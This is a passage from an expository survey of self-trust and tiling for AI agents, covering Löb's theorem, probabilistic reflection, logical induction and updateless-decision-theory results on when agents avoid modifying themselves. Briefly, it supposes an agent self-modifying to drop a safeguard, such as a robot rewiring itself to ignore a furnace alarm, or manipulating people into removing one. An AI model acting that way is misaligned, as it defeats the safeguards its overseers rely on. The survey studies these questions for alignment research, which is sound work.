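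For a theory like PA, neither principle by itself requires anyone to accept a new theorem. Their combination does, as Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, explain:

1. For any particular p and n, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p does code such a proof, T proves φ(n), and otherwise T can verify that p does not.
2. Let T′ be T with all these sentences as additional axioms. T already proves them, so by invariance, accepting T brings the commitments of T′.
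3. Weak arithmetic can see that all these sentences are axioms of T′. By reflection, one is committed to "for all p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".

This last statement is step 3 of the parent's argument, which moves from "provable" to "true" for all actions at once. The additional trust comes from using reflection to replace infinitely many axioms with one general claim. Anyone who wants to accept T without accepting that T is sound has to reject one of the two principles, and invariance seems hard to give up.

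Brauer (2022) also defends the thesis, but for the weaker schema that has a separate sentence for each φ. If the commitment were only to this schema, a parent could not use it to trust a successor, because the parent needs a single statement about all the successor's possible actions.

Łełyk and Nicolai's version begins with a justified belief in T and argues that the justification carries over to T's soundness. A proof checker cannot test whether a belief is justified. An agent might, for example, use PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". That axiom alone lets the agent prove no new never-claims. But if the agent automatically adopts its implicit commitments, it adds the soundness schema for its theory and can then prove that the theory is consistent, and therefore that PA is. This contradicts its added axiom, so the agent can now prove anything, including that every rewrite is safe.

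Invariance requires weak arithmetic to verify the procedure, and this condition also matters for agents. A successor might have the axioms of PA together with "0 does not code a contradiction in ZFC", "1 does not", "2 does not" and so on. If ZFC is consistent, PA already proves each of these by calculation, so the successor's theorems are exactly PA's. By reflection, accepting the successor's list commits one to "ZFC is consistent". Accepting PA does not commit the parent to this, since weak arithmetic cannot show that PA proves every item on the list, so the parent can have "ZFC is consistent" only by assuming it.

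### A parent with PA and a successor with ZFC

Suppose a parent agent that reasons in PA wants to build a successor that reasons in ZFC, a far stronger theory. The successor will run a furnace program only if it has a proof in ZFC that the program never opens both valves.

On the ladder, a parent cannot trust a theory stronger than its own. But PA does prove the following:

if ZFC is consistent, every never-claim that ZFC proves is true

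If the designers add "ZFC is consistent" to the parent's axioms, the parent can approve the successor. It doesn't need to know which program the successor will choose or how the successor will use infinite sets to reason about it, because PA can carry out the familiar argument about refuting false never-claims for all programs at once. A weaker assumption would not be enough, since consistency is equivalent to the soundness schema restricted to never-claims, as Łełyk and Nicolai note.

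PA cannot prove the assumption, but it is a modest one. The assumption is that one particular search never ends, and a designer can believe that even while regarding infinite sets as a useful fiction.

The arrangement also lasts only one generation. The successor reasons in ZFC and lacks the assumption, so it cannot approve another agent that reasons in ZFC. If the designers give the successor the assumption too, the parent has to assume that this enlarged theory is consistent.

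Halting claims require more, because ZFC could conceivably be consistent and still prove that a search for a contradiction in ZFC ends. If the parent could rule this out, it would have shown that ZFC remains consistent when "ZFC is consistent" is added as an axiom. This enlarged theory contains everything the parent assumes, so the parent would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent parent cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The parent therefore cannot trust the successor's halting claims in general without a stronger assumption.

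| What the parent assumes, beyond PA | Which of the successor's conclusions it can trust |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only those it can already prove |
| ZFC is consistent | Never-claims, including "this program finishes within n² steps" |
| ZFC proves no false halting claim | Also halting claims and "always finishes" claims |
| The uniform soundness schema for what ZFC proves about numbers | Every claim about whole numbers |

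### Translating a theory is different from trusting it

One might try to avoid these assumptions by translating the successor's theory into the parent's. Logicians call such a translation a relative interpretation. It replaces each basic notion of the successor's theory with a formula in the language of the parent's, and restricts "for every" to the objects that stand in for the originals. The translation succeeds if the parent's theory proves the translated version of every theorem of the successor's theory.

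ZFC interprets PA in this way. The empty set stands for 0, and each later number becomes the set of all smaller ones, so 3 becomes the set containing 0, 1 and 2. "For every number" becomes "for every set of this kind". A successor that reasons in ZFC can therefore use every theorem its parent proved in PA, but this gives the parent no reason to rely on the successor's work.

Translation in the other direction can be misleading. Feferman showed that PA interprets PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". A parent that reasons in PA can therefore translate every theorem of this theory, including "the search for a contradiction in PA ends", into a theorem of its own. The translation works because the objects that stand in for numbers need not match the parent's own numbers and can include extra elements like those of a nonstandard model. The translated sentence means that the search ends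 at one of these stand-in objects. This is true, but a controller that waits for the search to end before closing the valve will still leave it open forever.

The translation shows that the bad theory is consistent if PA is, which is enough for the parent to trust the theory's claims that a search never ends. To trust its claims that a search does end, the parent would also have to prove that the real search ends whenever the translated one does.

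Łełyk and Nicolai face the same difficulty when they extend their account to theories in different languages, and they settle on a stricter relation, bi-interpretability. Each theory must be translatable into the other, and each must define a matching between its own objects and the ones obtained by translating into the other theory and back. PA and its bad extension are translatable into each other but are not bi-interpretable. PA is bi-interpretable with a suitable theory of finite sets, so an agent could switch between those two and keep the same commitments, though it would gain no new theorems about programs.

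## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

A parent that adopts "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom treats the statement as certain, although its designers may only think it very likely. An agent that uses probabilities could be as confident in the statement as they are. It could also approve a successor that is probably right, without proving that the successor is always right. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but it also gives up a guarantee that proofs provided.

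### A suggestion can be bad news

A new observation can overturn a probable conclusion, though never a proof, and another program's suggestion counts as an observation too.

In an example adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, a fair coin has landed out of an agent's sight. Pulling a lever pays $10 if the coin shows heads and $40 if it shows tails, so the agent values the lever at $25. It could take a sure $20 instead. Another program has seen the coin and suggests the lever only when the coin shows heads. An agent that considers only the $25 average accepts every suggestion and gets $10 each time. An agent that knows the program's rule takes the $20 whenever the program suggests the lever.

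A proof-based agent can ignore where a suggestion comes from, but an agent that works with averages has to consider why the proposer suggested this action and not another. Separating an untrusted proposer from a trusted checker therefore protects the second agent much less.

The parent has the same problem with its successor. The parent may know that the successor pulls the lever only if it values doing so at $20 or more. But the parent can't conclude that the lever is worth $20 whenever the successor pulls it, because the successor may not know how the suggestions come about. The parent needs the stronger belief that, given that the successor values an action at $20 or more, the action is worth at least $20 on average. This is the probabilistic counterpart of step 3 in the parent's argument, the move from "provable" to "true".

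### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem would block this kind of trust too, and found that it has no direct counterpart for probabilities. For an agent that assigns a probability P(φ) to a statement φ and can also reason about P, a probabilistic version of the theorem might be that if the agent can prove "if P(φ) ≥ 0.8, then φ", it can prove φ.

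To imitate the old proof, let L be the sentence "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose P(L) ≥ 0.91.
2. Then I am almost certain that P(L) ≥ 0.9.
3. L and "P(L) ≥ 0.9" together imply φ, so P(φ) is at least about 0.91.
4. This is more than 0.8, so φ is true, by the assumption about φ.

The agent has now proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.91, then φ". In the original proof, the corresponding line was L itself, and the rest followed quickly. Here the threshold in L is 0.9, not 0.91, so the argument stops. The gap comes from line 2, the counterpart of D3, which allows for a small error in what the agent knows about its own probabilities. The gap shrinks as the error does, but disappears only when the error is exactly zero.

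Some other proof might still have worked, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Let φ be "3 · 5 = 12". The agent can prove that 3 · 5 is not 12, and therefore that it gives this fact a probability of at least 0.99. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(3 · 5 = 12) is at most 0.01. It can then prove "if P(3 · 5 = 12) ≥ 0.8, then 3 · 5 = 12", because it can disprove the first half. Yet the agent cannot prove that 3 · 5 = 12 unless its theory is inconsistent.

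In the register example, the parent could not rule out that its successor would "prove" that 3 and 5 were a good pair, but a parent of the kind Armstrong describes can rule out that a successor with the same probabilities will be confident that they are.

The small error is necessary. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a modest theory of probability becomes inconsistent when it includes the rule that an agent certain of something is also certain that it is certain. The proof is a variant of the Knower Paradox that uses the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence". If an agent were certain of this sentence, the rule would make it certain that it was certain, and therefore certain that the sentence was false. The rest of the argument is the same as in the Knower Paradox.

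Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback, as *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes. Critch's programs used the theorem to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the method does not carry over directly to programs that use probabilities. The post looks for a replacement in Payor's lemma, which Critch had recently written about. Let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it assigns probability at least 0.9 to the sentence "if P(x) ≥ 0.9, then x". This sentence follows from x, so if the programs assign x probability at least 0.9, they assign the sentence at least that much too, and they cooperate. This proves the sentence, so the programs assign it probability at least 0.9 and do cooperate. The argument needs no counterpart of D3, the condition that probability weakens.

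### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

Armstrong's argument describes an agent that knows its own probabilities with a tiny error. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proved that such probabilities exist, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

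So if the agent's probability for rain lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, the agent is certain that it does.

The hard case is a sentence G that means "you assign me a probability below 30%". An agent that knew its probabilities exactly would be stuck, since G is true if it gets 29% and false if it gets 30%. The reflection principle leaves one possibility:

- If P(G) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(G) is above 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
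- If P(G) were 0.2, the agent would be certain that P(G) is below 0.3. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The agent is now certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer pair of fractions on either side of 0.3. But it is not certain which side of 0.3 P(G) falls on. It gives a 30% chance that P(G) is slightly below 0.3, as the definition of G requires.

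A fixed-point theorem shows that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, but no program could calculate that assignment. The probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of logic and give every theorem a probability of 1. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that a coherent agent is certain of the output of every program that halts, before running any. It can't be unsure about the result of a long calculation, which is the kind of uncertainty an agent has about a successor's reasoning.

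*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, stated that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing the obstacle would require a version that a computer can run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. This early probabilistic logic also turned out to suffer from a form of the procrastination paradox.

One might also ask that the probability an agent gives to "every number has this property" be the limit, as n grows, of the probability it gives to the first n cases all being true. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that if such probabilities take the whole numbers to be exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, they give 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Reasoning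 with probabilities therefore doesn't make it easy for an agent to pass the test of believing a general claim whenever it believes each case.

### Probabilities as market prices

A program can still approximate coherent probabilities by revising its estimates as it finds proofs. Requiring only that these estimates converge is a weak standard, because the program could give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a stricter standard based on betting and gives an algorithm that meets it.

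In a hypothetical market that opens once a day, a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The price on day n is the agent's probability for φ that day, written Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile, a slow process outputs theorems. On day n it might output every theorem that has a PA proof of at most n characters.

Traders are programs that use past and current prices to choose what to buy and sell. Each may use computing time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if, across all assignments of true and false that the published theorems still allow, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

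This condition has many consequences. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed near 20 cents for large n. A trader could sell a small amount each day and profit in the long run, since about a tenth of the digits should be 7s. So the price must approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits. Now suppose a fast program generates a sequence of furnace controllers, and PA can prove each one safe, although the proofs keep getting longer. A trader that detects the pattern can buy shares in "controller n is safe" while they are cheap. The price on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the proof for controller n will not appear for another million days.

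To build the market, Garrabrant and colleagues had to handle a sentence much like G: "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents." A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. They therefore require strategies to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, for instance, must reduce its purchases smoothly to zero as the price rises, so at some price in between it doesn't trade. In effect, traders see prices with limited precision, much as Christiano's agent knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny error.

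The algorithm gradually combines the traders into a single firm and limits each one's budget so that no trader's losses can hide another's winnings. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices. These prices keep the firm from exploiting the market, so no single trader can exploit it either, because the firm could then do the same.

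### What a logical inductor learns about proofs

Suppose the published theorems come from PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's confidence on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches certainty as n grows. The same is true of ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. The proof-based parent with a ZFC successor had to assume that ZFC is consistent, whereas a logical inductor gains much of the same trust from experience.

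Any program could do as well by assuming every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. A logical inductor does better when a fast program lists inconsistent theories. The probability the inductor assigns on day n to theory n being consistent approaches zero as n grows, even if the theory's shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found.

By contrast, the inductor's probability for the unlimited statement "PA is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because the theorems of PA never exclude the extra elements of nonstandard models. The earlier controller closes the furnace valve only when it finds a contradiction in PA, so the inductor never becomes certain that the valve will stay open. But it comes to give almost no probability to the valve closing within f(n) ticks, which is enough to reject the controller if the goal has a deadline.

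### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor can also estimate its own future prices. Let f(n) be a day later than n. By one theorem, Pₙ(φ) is approximately equal to the inductor's expectation, on day n, of P_f(n)(φ). The inductor therefore does not expect its opinion to drift in a particular direction.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why an agent may not trust its future self even if its current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose an agent now gives φ a probability of 50%, and expects that next year it will give φ either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. The average is 50%, as required. But the agent might also believe that its future self will get the answer backward, so that φ is false whenever next year's probability is 90%. It would then be foolish to let its future self make decisions based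 on that probability.

Trust would mean that, given that its future probability for φ will exceed p, the agent's present probability is at least p. This cannot hold exactly, because of sentences such as "my price on day f(n) will be 50 cents or less". Given that the price will be above 50 cents, that sentence is certainly false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a ramp. Let w be 0 if the future price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in proportion in between. With p at 0.9 and δ at 0.02, a future price of 0.91 gives w the value ½. The self-trust theorem is then

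Eₙ[true(φ) · w] ≳ p · Eₙ[w]

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and true(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem allows a different φ each day, provided a fast program can write out the questions.

If w took only the values 0 and 1, dividing by Eₙ[w] would give the statement about trust above. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 90% sure that a furnace program is safe, then under that supposition it is already at least 90% sure that the program is safe. It doesn't need to know what it will conclude or why, so this satisfies the Vingean principle. The lever problem does not arise between an inductor and its later self, because the later self has all the published theorems the earlier one had. But a successor written as a different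 program may lack some of the parent's information.

These results describe only the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the day on which an agent must approve a rewrite. Early beliefs also depend on an arbitrary starting point. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes computing time and has poor bounds on how quickly its good properties appear. The algorithm assigns probabilities but makes no decisions, so somebody still has to build an agent around it.

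### Two attempts to make inductors tile

In 2018 a forum contributor writing as Diffractor published two attempts to show that such an agent would keep its own way of making decisions. In both, Diffractor considered whether an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to hand control to some other program.

The first attempt presents a theorem by a colleague about an agent that chooses between two actions at each step and considers letting another program choose its next few actions. For the next step alone, the agent expects its own choice to be at least as good as the program's, because it picks the action with the higher expected utility. It will judge the following step the same way when it gets there, and it can adopt that judgment now because it trusts its future expectations. Repeating the argument extends the result to any fixed number of steps, in the limit as the inductor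 runs for longer.

The theorem applies only if the other program quickly computes a list of actions without looking at the agent's probabilities, since the proof has to state those actions explicitly. This requirement removes most of what the Vingean principle was meant to provide. The agent must also estimate utilities accurately after any recent sequence of actions, including sequences it would never take. For 20 steps there are more than a million sequences, and the agent gets no feedback from actions it doesn't try.

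A longer plan requires the agent to trust itself at more steps, and the inductor's small errors accumulate. Diffractor compares the agent to someone who is sure that a steady swimmer would reach a distant island, but who stays ashore because he doesn't quite trust himself to keep swimming at every moment. To use invented numbers, if the swim has 500 stretches and he has an independent 99% chance of completing each one, his chance of reaching the island is less than 1%.

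The second attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looks only one step ahead. It makes four assumptions:

1. "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take.
2. The environment is fair, so that an action sequence doesn't become worse merely because the agent's own decision rule chose it.
3. The agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and can copy it.
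4. The agent trusts its future expectations even under a supposition, such as "suppose I switch to this rival".

The first assumption excludes some familiar ways of rating actions. Suppose an agent picks heads or tails and loses if its choice matches the guess of a predictor that is always right. An agent that calculates how each choice would have done against the predictor's past guesses may rate heads and tails at 0.5 each, but rate "I take an action" at 0 because it always loses. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the guess rates all three at 0, which satisfies the assumption.

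The third assumption matters when another program has a skill the agent lacks. Diffractor's example is an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". If the agent only half remembers the steps and another program knows them, the agent has a reason to become that program. But if the agent can see the program's next move, it can copy the move without modifying itself.

Switching to a rival cannot look strictly better to today's agent than continuing as a maximizer. Tomorrow's maximizer could see the rival's move and either copy it or do something better, so it would expect to do at least as well as the rival, and today's agent trusts that expectation. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent keeps building maximizers.

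Diffractor considered the result unsatisfactory. The proof uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The proof also requires the agent to always choose the best action. But the agent needs to explore by occasionally trying each action at random, or its estimates of what would follow from untried actions become meaningless.

A commenter objected to the fourth assumption, noting that an inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory cannot prove. Diffractor replied that the proof needs only suppositions that the next day will settle, such as which action the agent took, but he later became less confident about conditional trust in general. He also did not know whether such agents would press the button in the procrastination paradox. The construction does not cover updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the response it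 would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

### When one inductor should trust another

Since co-writing *Understanding Trust*, Demski has moved from studying a logical inductor's trust in itself to studying its trust in a different inductor. In his current model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second.

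The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because the AI is not a later stage of the human inductor. Two inductors given the same theorems will eventually agree on everything the theory proves or refutes, but their long-run probabilities for a sentence such as "PA is consistent" may differ. People may also be unsure about questions that no proof will settle, including moral ones, and Demski hopes the model will help explain how to give an AI feedback on these.

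*What comes with cheap math*, Demski's 2026 account of the work, takes its standard of trust from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper. The standard, called total trust, requires that for every quantity X and threshold t, your estimate of X is at least t given that the expert's estimate is at least t. This is what the parent needed in the lever example, and it is close in form to the self-trust theorem. If you totally trust an expert who wants the same outcome as you, you expect to do at least as well in any decision by letting the expert choose as by choosing yourself.

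*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines what happens without that last condition. Suppose a person picks the right furnace setting 60% of the time, and an AI always knows the right setting. If the AI wants the right setting too, the person should let it choose. If the AI wants a setting that is right only half the time, the person will do better choosing alone, even though the AI's beliefs are more accurate. Whether to hand over the choice then depends on how accurate the AI is, how far its goals differ from the person's and what new options it would have. A parent that writes its successor's goal into the code can avoid some of this difficulty, but people who train an AI cannot simply read its goal in the program.

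Demski and Anson Berns have been translating total trust into the setting of logical inductors and testing proposals for trustworthy AI against it. Berns has focused on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They worked largely through Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote proofs for Lean to check. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but several times the statement it checked differed considerably from its English description. When Demski wrote about this work, he had not read the Lean proofs and was working through the arguments himself before publishing them.

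He also notes that the model uses a simple decision theory, leaves out forecasts that come true because people act on them, and covers only what people should ask an AI to do, not whether training would produce an AI that does it.

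## Expected-utility agents with no reason to modify themselves

*Understanding Trust* addresses how an agent chooses its actions, which logical induction leaves out. Demski and colleagues define trust there in terms of modification: a parent trusts a successor if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the successor. Whether it trusts the successor therefore depends on which modifications are available. For example, a parent might not want to change its successor's camera settings but still want to rewrite its planner.

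To trust its successor in this sense, a parent only has to expect no gain from interfering, so the definition naturally suits agents that maximize expected utility. The parent doesn't need a proof that the successor's actions will be good. Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach and now works on expected-utility agents.

Safety properties rarely tile by themselves, because the argument that an agent will keep a safeguard relies on other facts about the agent, such as how it makes decisions, and these must also last. Demski and colleagues therefore study whole descriptions of an agent. They want tiling results even for systems whose designers believe they have ruled out self-modification, because the designers could be wrong and because an agent that wants to lose a safeguard might manipulate people into removing it.

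### Modifying and pretending to modify

In the model, a policy is a table that lists one action for each observation the agent might make. An observation includes the agent's memory, so if someone asks the agent the same question twice and it remembers the first time, the second time is a new observation.

Some actions, called self-modifying, overwrite entries in the table. For example, a robot might solder its own circuit board at noon, which changes its response to the furnace alarm from "shut the valve" to "ignore it". For every such action m, the model includes an ordinary action m̂ that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. In this example, m̂ is pretending to solder.

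One can now remove the self-modification without changing the robot's outward behavior. The new table has the robot pretend to solder at noon and ignore the alarm from the start. Repeating this step removes any self-modifying actions left in the table. The result is the effective policy, written eff(p) for a policy p. Demski and colleagues assume that this process always ends and gives a single answer, which excludes endless loops and pairs of modifications that would overwrite each other. They also assume that a modification always works and that its effect doesn't depend on what the table contained before.

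### Updateless decision theory

The agents in *Understanding Trust* use updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's 2009 proposal that an agent should act as it would have committed to acting before observing anything.

The counterfactual mugging problem shows the difference this makes. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

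Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which rates an action by its effects, then refuses. So does one that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it is evidence for. Either agent would want to turn itself into a payer before the flip, so neither theory tiles. A UDT agent still judges its response by the probabilities it had before the flip, so it pays without needing to commit in advance.

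Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, works out one entry of the table at a time. At observation o, it takes the action a that maximizes

E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here u is the agent's utility, E is the expected value under the agent's original probabilities, and π* is the agent's own name for its policy. The condition π*(o) = a means "I do a when I observe o". The agent may be unsure which actions π* assigns to other observations.

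In 2010 Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses either a red button or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and has it choose again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent knows these payoffs throughout.

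Suppose the agent thinks that its other self will press red with probability p, whatever it does now. Then red is worth 5p dollars and green is worth 10(1 − p) dollars. Red is better when 5p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 2/3. At p = 0.8, for example, red is worth $4 and green $2. If the agent has this belief in both rounds, it presses red twice and earns $5, and its belief turns out to be correct.

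The trap exists only because the agent knows which round it is in. If the two rounds looked identical, they would share one entry in the table, and UDT 1.0 would press green both times.

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole table at once. It adopts the policy p that maximizes

E(u | π* = p)

Two green presses are worth more than any other pair, so UDT 1.1 always chooses them.

A UDT 1.0 agent in the trap would modify itself. When p is 0.8, pressing green and rewiring itself to press green next time is worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red. Any theorem that UDT 1.0 agents don't modify themselves therefore has to exclude such traps.

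### Two short theorems

An environment could also reward self-modification directly, for example by fining every agent that has never rewired itself. A tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption to exclude this. Punishing an agent for walking east is fair, because it could have walked another way. Punishing an agent because its program is in C++ and not Python is unfair. The assumption of Policy Fairness says that only effective behavior affects a policy's value:

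if eff(p) = eff(q), then E(u | π* = p) = E(u | π* = q)

The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that, under Policy Fairness, an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Any such policy p has the same effective behavior as eff(p), which contains no self-modification, so the two have equal value. The agent may be indifferent between them, but it behaves the same whichever it chooses.

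Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust. An agent that could do this calculation would have solved all its future problems in advance, and we should not expect that under the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 leaves the other decisions open, so it is a better candidate. To exclude the button trap, Demski and colleagues add an assumption they call Policy Coordination. Let s be the table of responses the agent actually has. If some policy p is at least as good as s overall, then each single response in p must also look at least as good as the response in s:

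if E(u | π* = p) ≥ E(u | π* = s), then E(u | π*(o) = p(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = s(o)) for every o

The button trap violates this because two green presses are worth more than two red presses, even though one green press looks worse than one red press.

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred such an action m at observation o, so that s(o) = m. By fairness, eff(s) is as good as s. By coordination, the action that eff(s) lists for o looks at least as good as m. That action is ordinary, which contradicts the strict preference for m.

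The trouble with this proof is that the agent never examines how it makes decisions. It trusts itself because Policy Coordination amounts to a belief that its decisions are good, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Their main theorem again concerns UDT 1.0, but now the agent has to use the rule that produces its later choice to work out that the choice will be good. The theorem compares two entries in the table. At observation o, the agent considers a self-modifying action m that would force it to take action ā at another observation, ō.

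Write E(a; b) for the expected utility if the agent does a at o and b at ō, and E(a) for the expected utility if it does a at o and leaves ō open. Below, a is always an ordinary action, and b is any action at ō. Two descriptions of the later action matter:

- B is "whatever I would do at ō as part of the best pair of actions".
- R is "whatever looks best at ō by itself", which is what UDT 1.0 does there.

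The agent can use both descriptions without knowing which action they pick out. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** The action m overwrites only the entry for ō, which is not o itself, and the forced action ā is an ordinary one.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying is worth exactly as much as pretending to, if the agent was going to do ā at ō anyway: E(m) = E(m̂; ā).
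- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Expecting to do B is worth at least as much as the best pair: max E(a; B) ≥ max E(a; b).
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that B and R are the same action: P(B = R) = 1.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow its rule: P(π*(ō) = R) = 1.

The proof is a chain that starts with the value of modifying and ends with the value of the best ordinary action:

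| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| E(m) = E(m̂; ā) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ max E(a; ā), over all a | m̂ is one of the ordinary actions |
| ≤ max E(a; b), over all a and b | ā is one of the actions at ō |
| ≤ max E(a; B), over all a | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = max E(a; R), over all a | Action Coordination |
| = max E(a), over all a | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So some ordinary action looks at least as good as m, and the agent has no reason to modify itself.

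In the button game, let m be "press green and rewire yourself to press green next time". m is worth $10, the same as pretending to rewire and then pressing green in both rounds, and no pair is worth more. If the agent is sure that its rule will choose well in the second round, pressing green without rewiring is also worth $10, so rewiring adds nothing.

No step in the chain requires the agent to know what R is, so the theorem, unlike the result of Everitt and colleagues, satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally.

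An appendix to *Understanding Trust* gives an earlier version of the theorem, with the slightly different conclusion that m is no better than its own pretend version, m̂. This version requires a stronger assumption about coordination, under which learning one of the agent's responses never changes which response is best elsewhere. The button game violates this assumption whatever the agent believes, because the best second press matches the color of the first.

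### What the assumptions demand

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. Suppose the agent in the button game knows its rule and is certain that B and R are the same, but has not finished the calculation and is only 90% sure they are green. Pressing green without rewiring is then worth 0.9 × $10 = $9. Rewiring is worth $10, so the agent rewires itself. The agent violates the assumption because expecting to do B is worth only $9, while the best pair is worth $10.

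An agent that satisfies the assumption must know how good the result of its action will be, even if it doesn't know what the action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption plays the same role as step 3 of the proof-based parent's argument. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out here, but we still need an explanation of where an agent would get such confidence.

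Because the assumption is an inequality, an agent that overestimates the value of its later choices also satisfies it. Such an agent would not modify itself even when a change would help. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent trusts itself, but that trust may be mistaken.

Action Coordination still rules out the button trap by assumption. An agent that expects its other self to press red finds that R is red and B is green, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Action Coordination is some improvement on Policy Coordination, since the agent now has to derive its trust from its rule. But an agent that faces such a trap would still want to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

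In the proof, the agent also calculates expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues say that using the self-referential probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors would improve the theorem, but the result would still be unrealistic because no computer could calculate those probabilities.

Besides strange fines for using C++, the fairness assumptions exclude cases where a customer reads an agent's code and trades only if it contains a hard-wired promise to deliver. A customer might require this because they cannot follow the agent's reasoning well enough to predict that it will deliver anyway. The agent would then benefit from adding the promise to its code, even though its behavior would stay the same. People who inspect AI systems may well treat those systems according to how they reason. The model also ignores the time and computation that reasoning takes, so it gives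 an agent no reason to want a faster program that makes the same choices.

Limited Self-Modification is just as unrealistic. An agent that replaces ten lines of its planning code may change its response to thousands of observations. Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax this assumption considerably, but not drop it for agents that learn. A learning agent cannot find out from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

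Demski has since relaxed the assumption that modifications are special actions that always work. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and calls this an incremental improvement. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, that instances of a UDT agent could communicate. In the button game, it would be enough for the agent to leave itself a note saying which button it pressed first.

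### Agents that have to compute their beliefs

The theorems assume that the agent's original probabilities are a sensible starting point, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. A UDT agent built on a logical inductor would therefore be bound by commitments it would have made before it had done any thinking.

Demski and colleagues use a variation of counterfactual mugging to show what they would want instead. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration flips before the flip that counts. What UDT 1.1 advises depends on how the predictor decides whether to pay on tails:

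- If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after these particular demonstrations, the agent should use them. Paying is worthwhile when the chance of heads is below 10/11. After 20 heads in 20 demonstrations the chance is 21/22, so the agent refuses.
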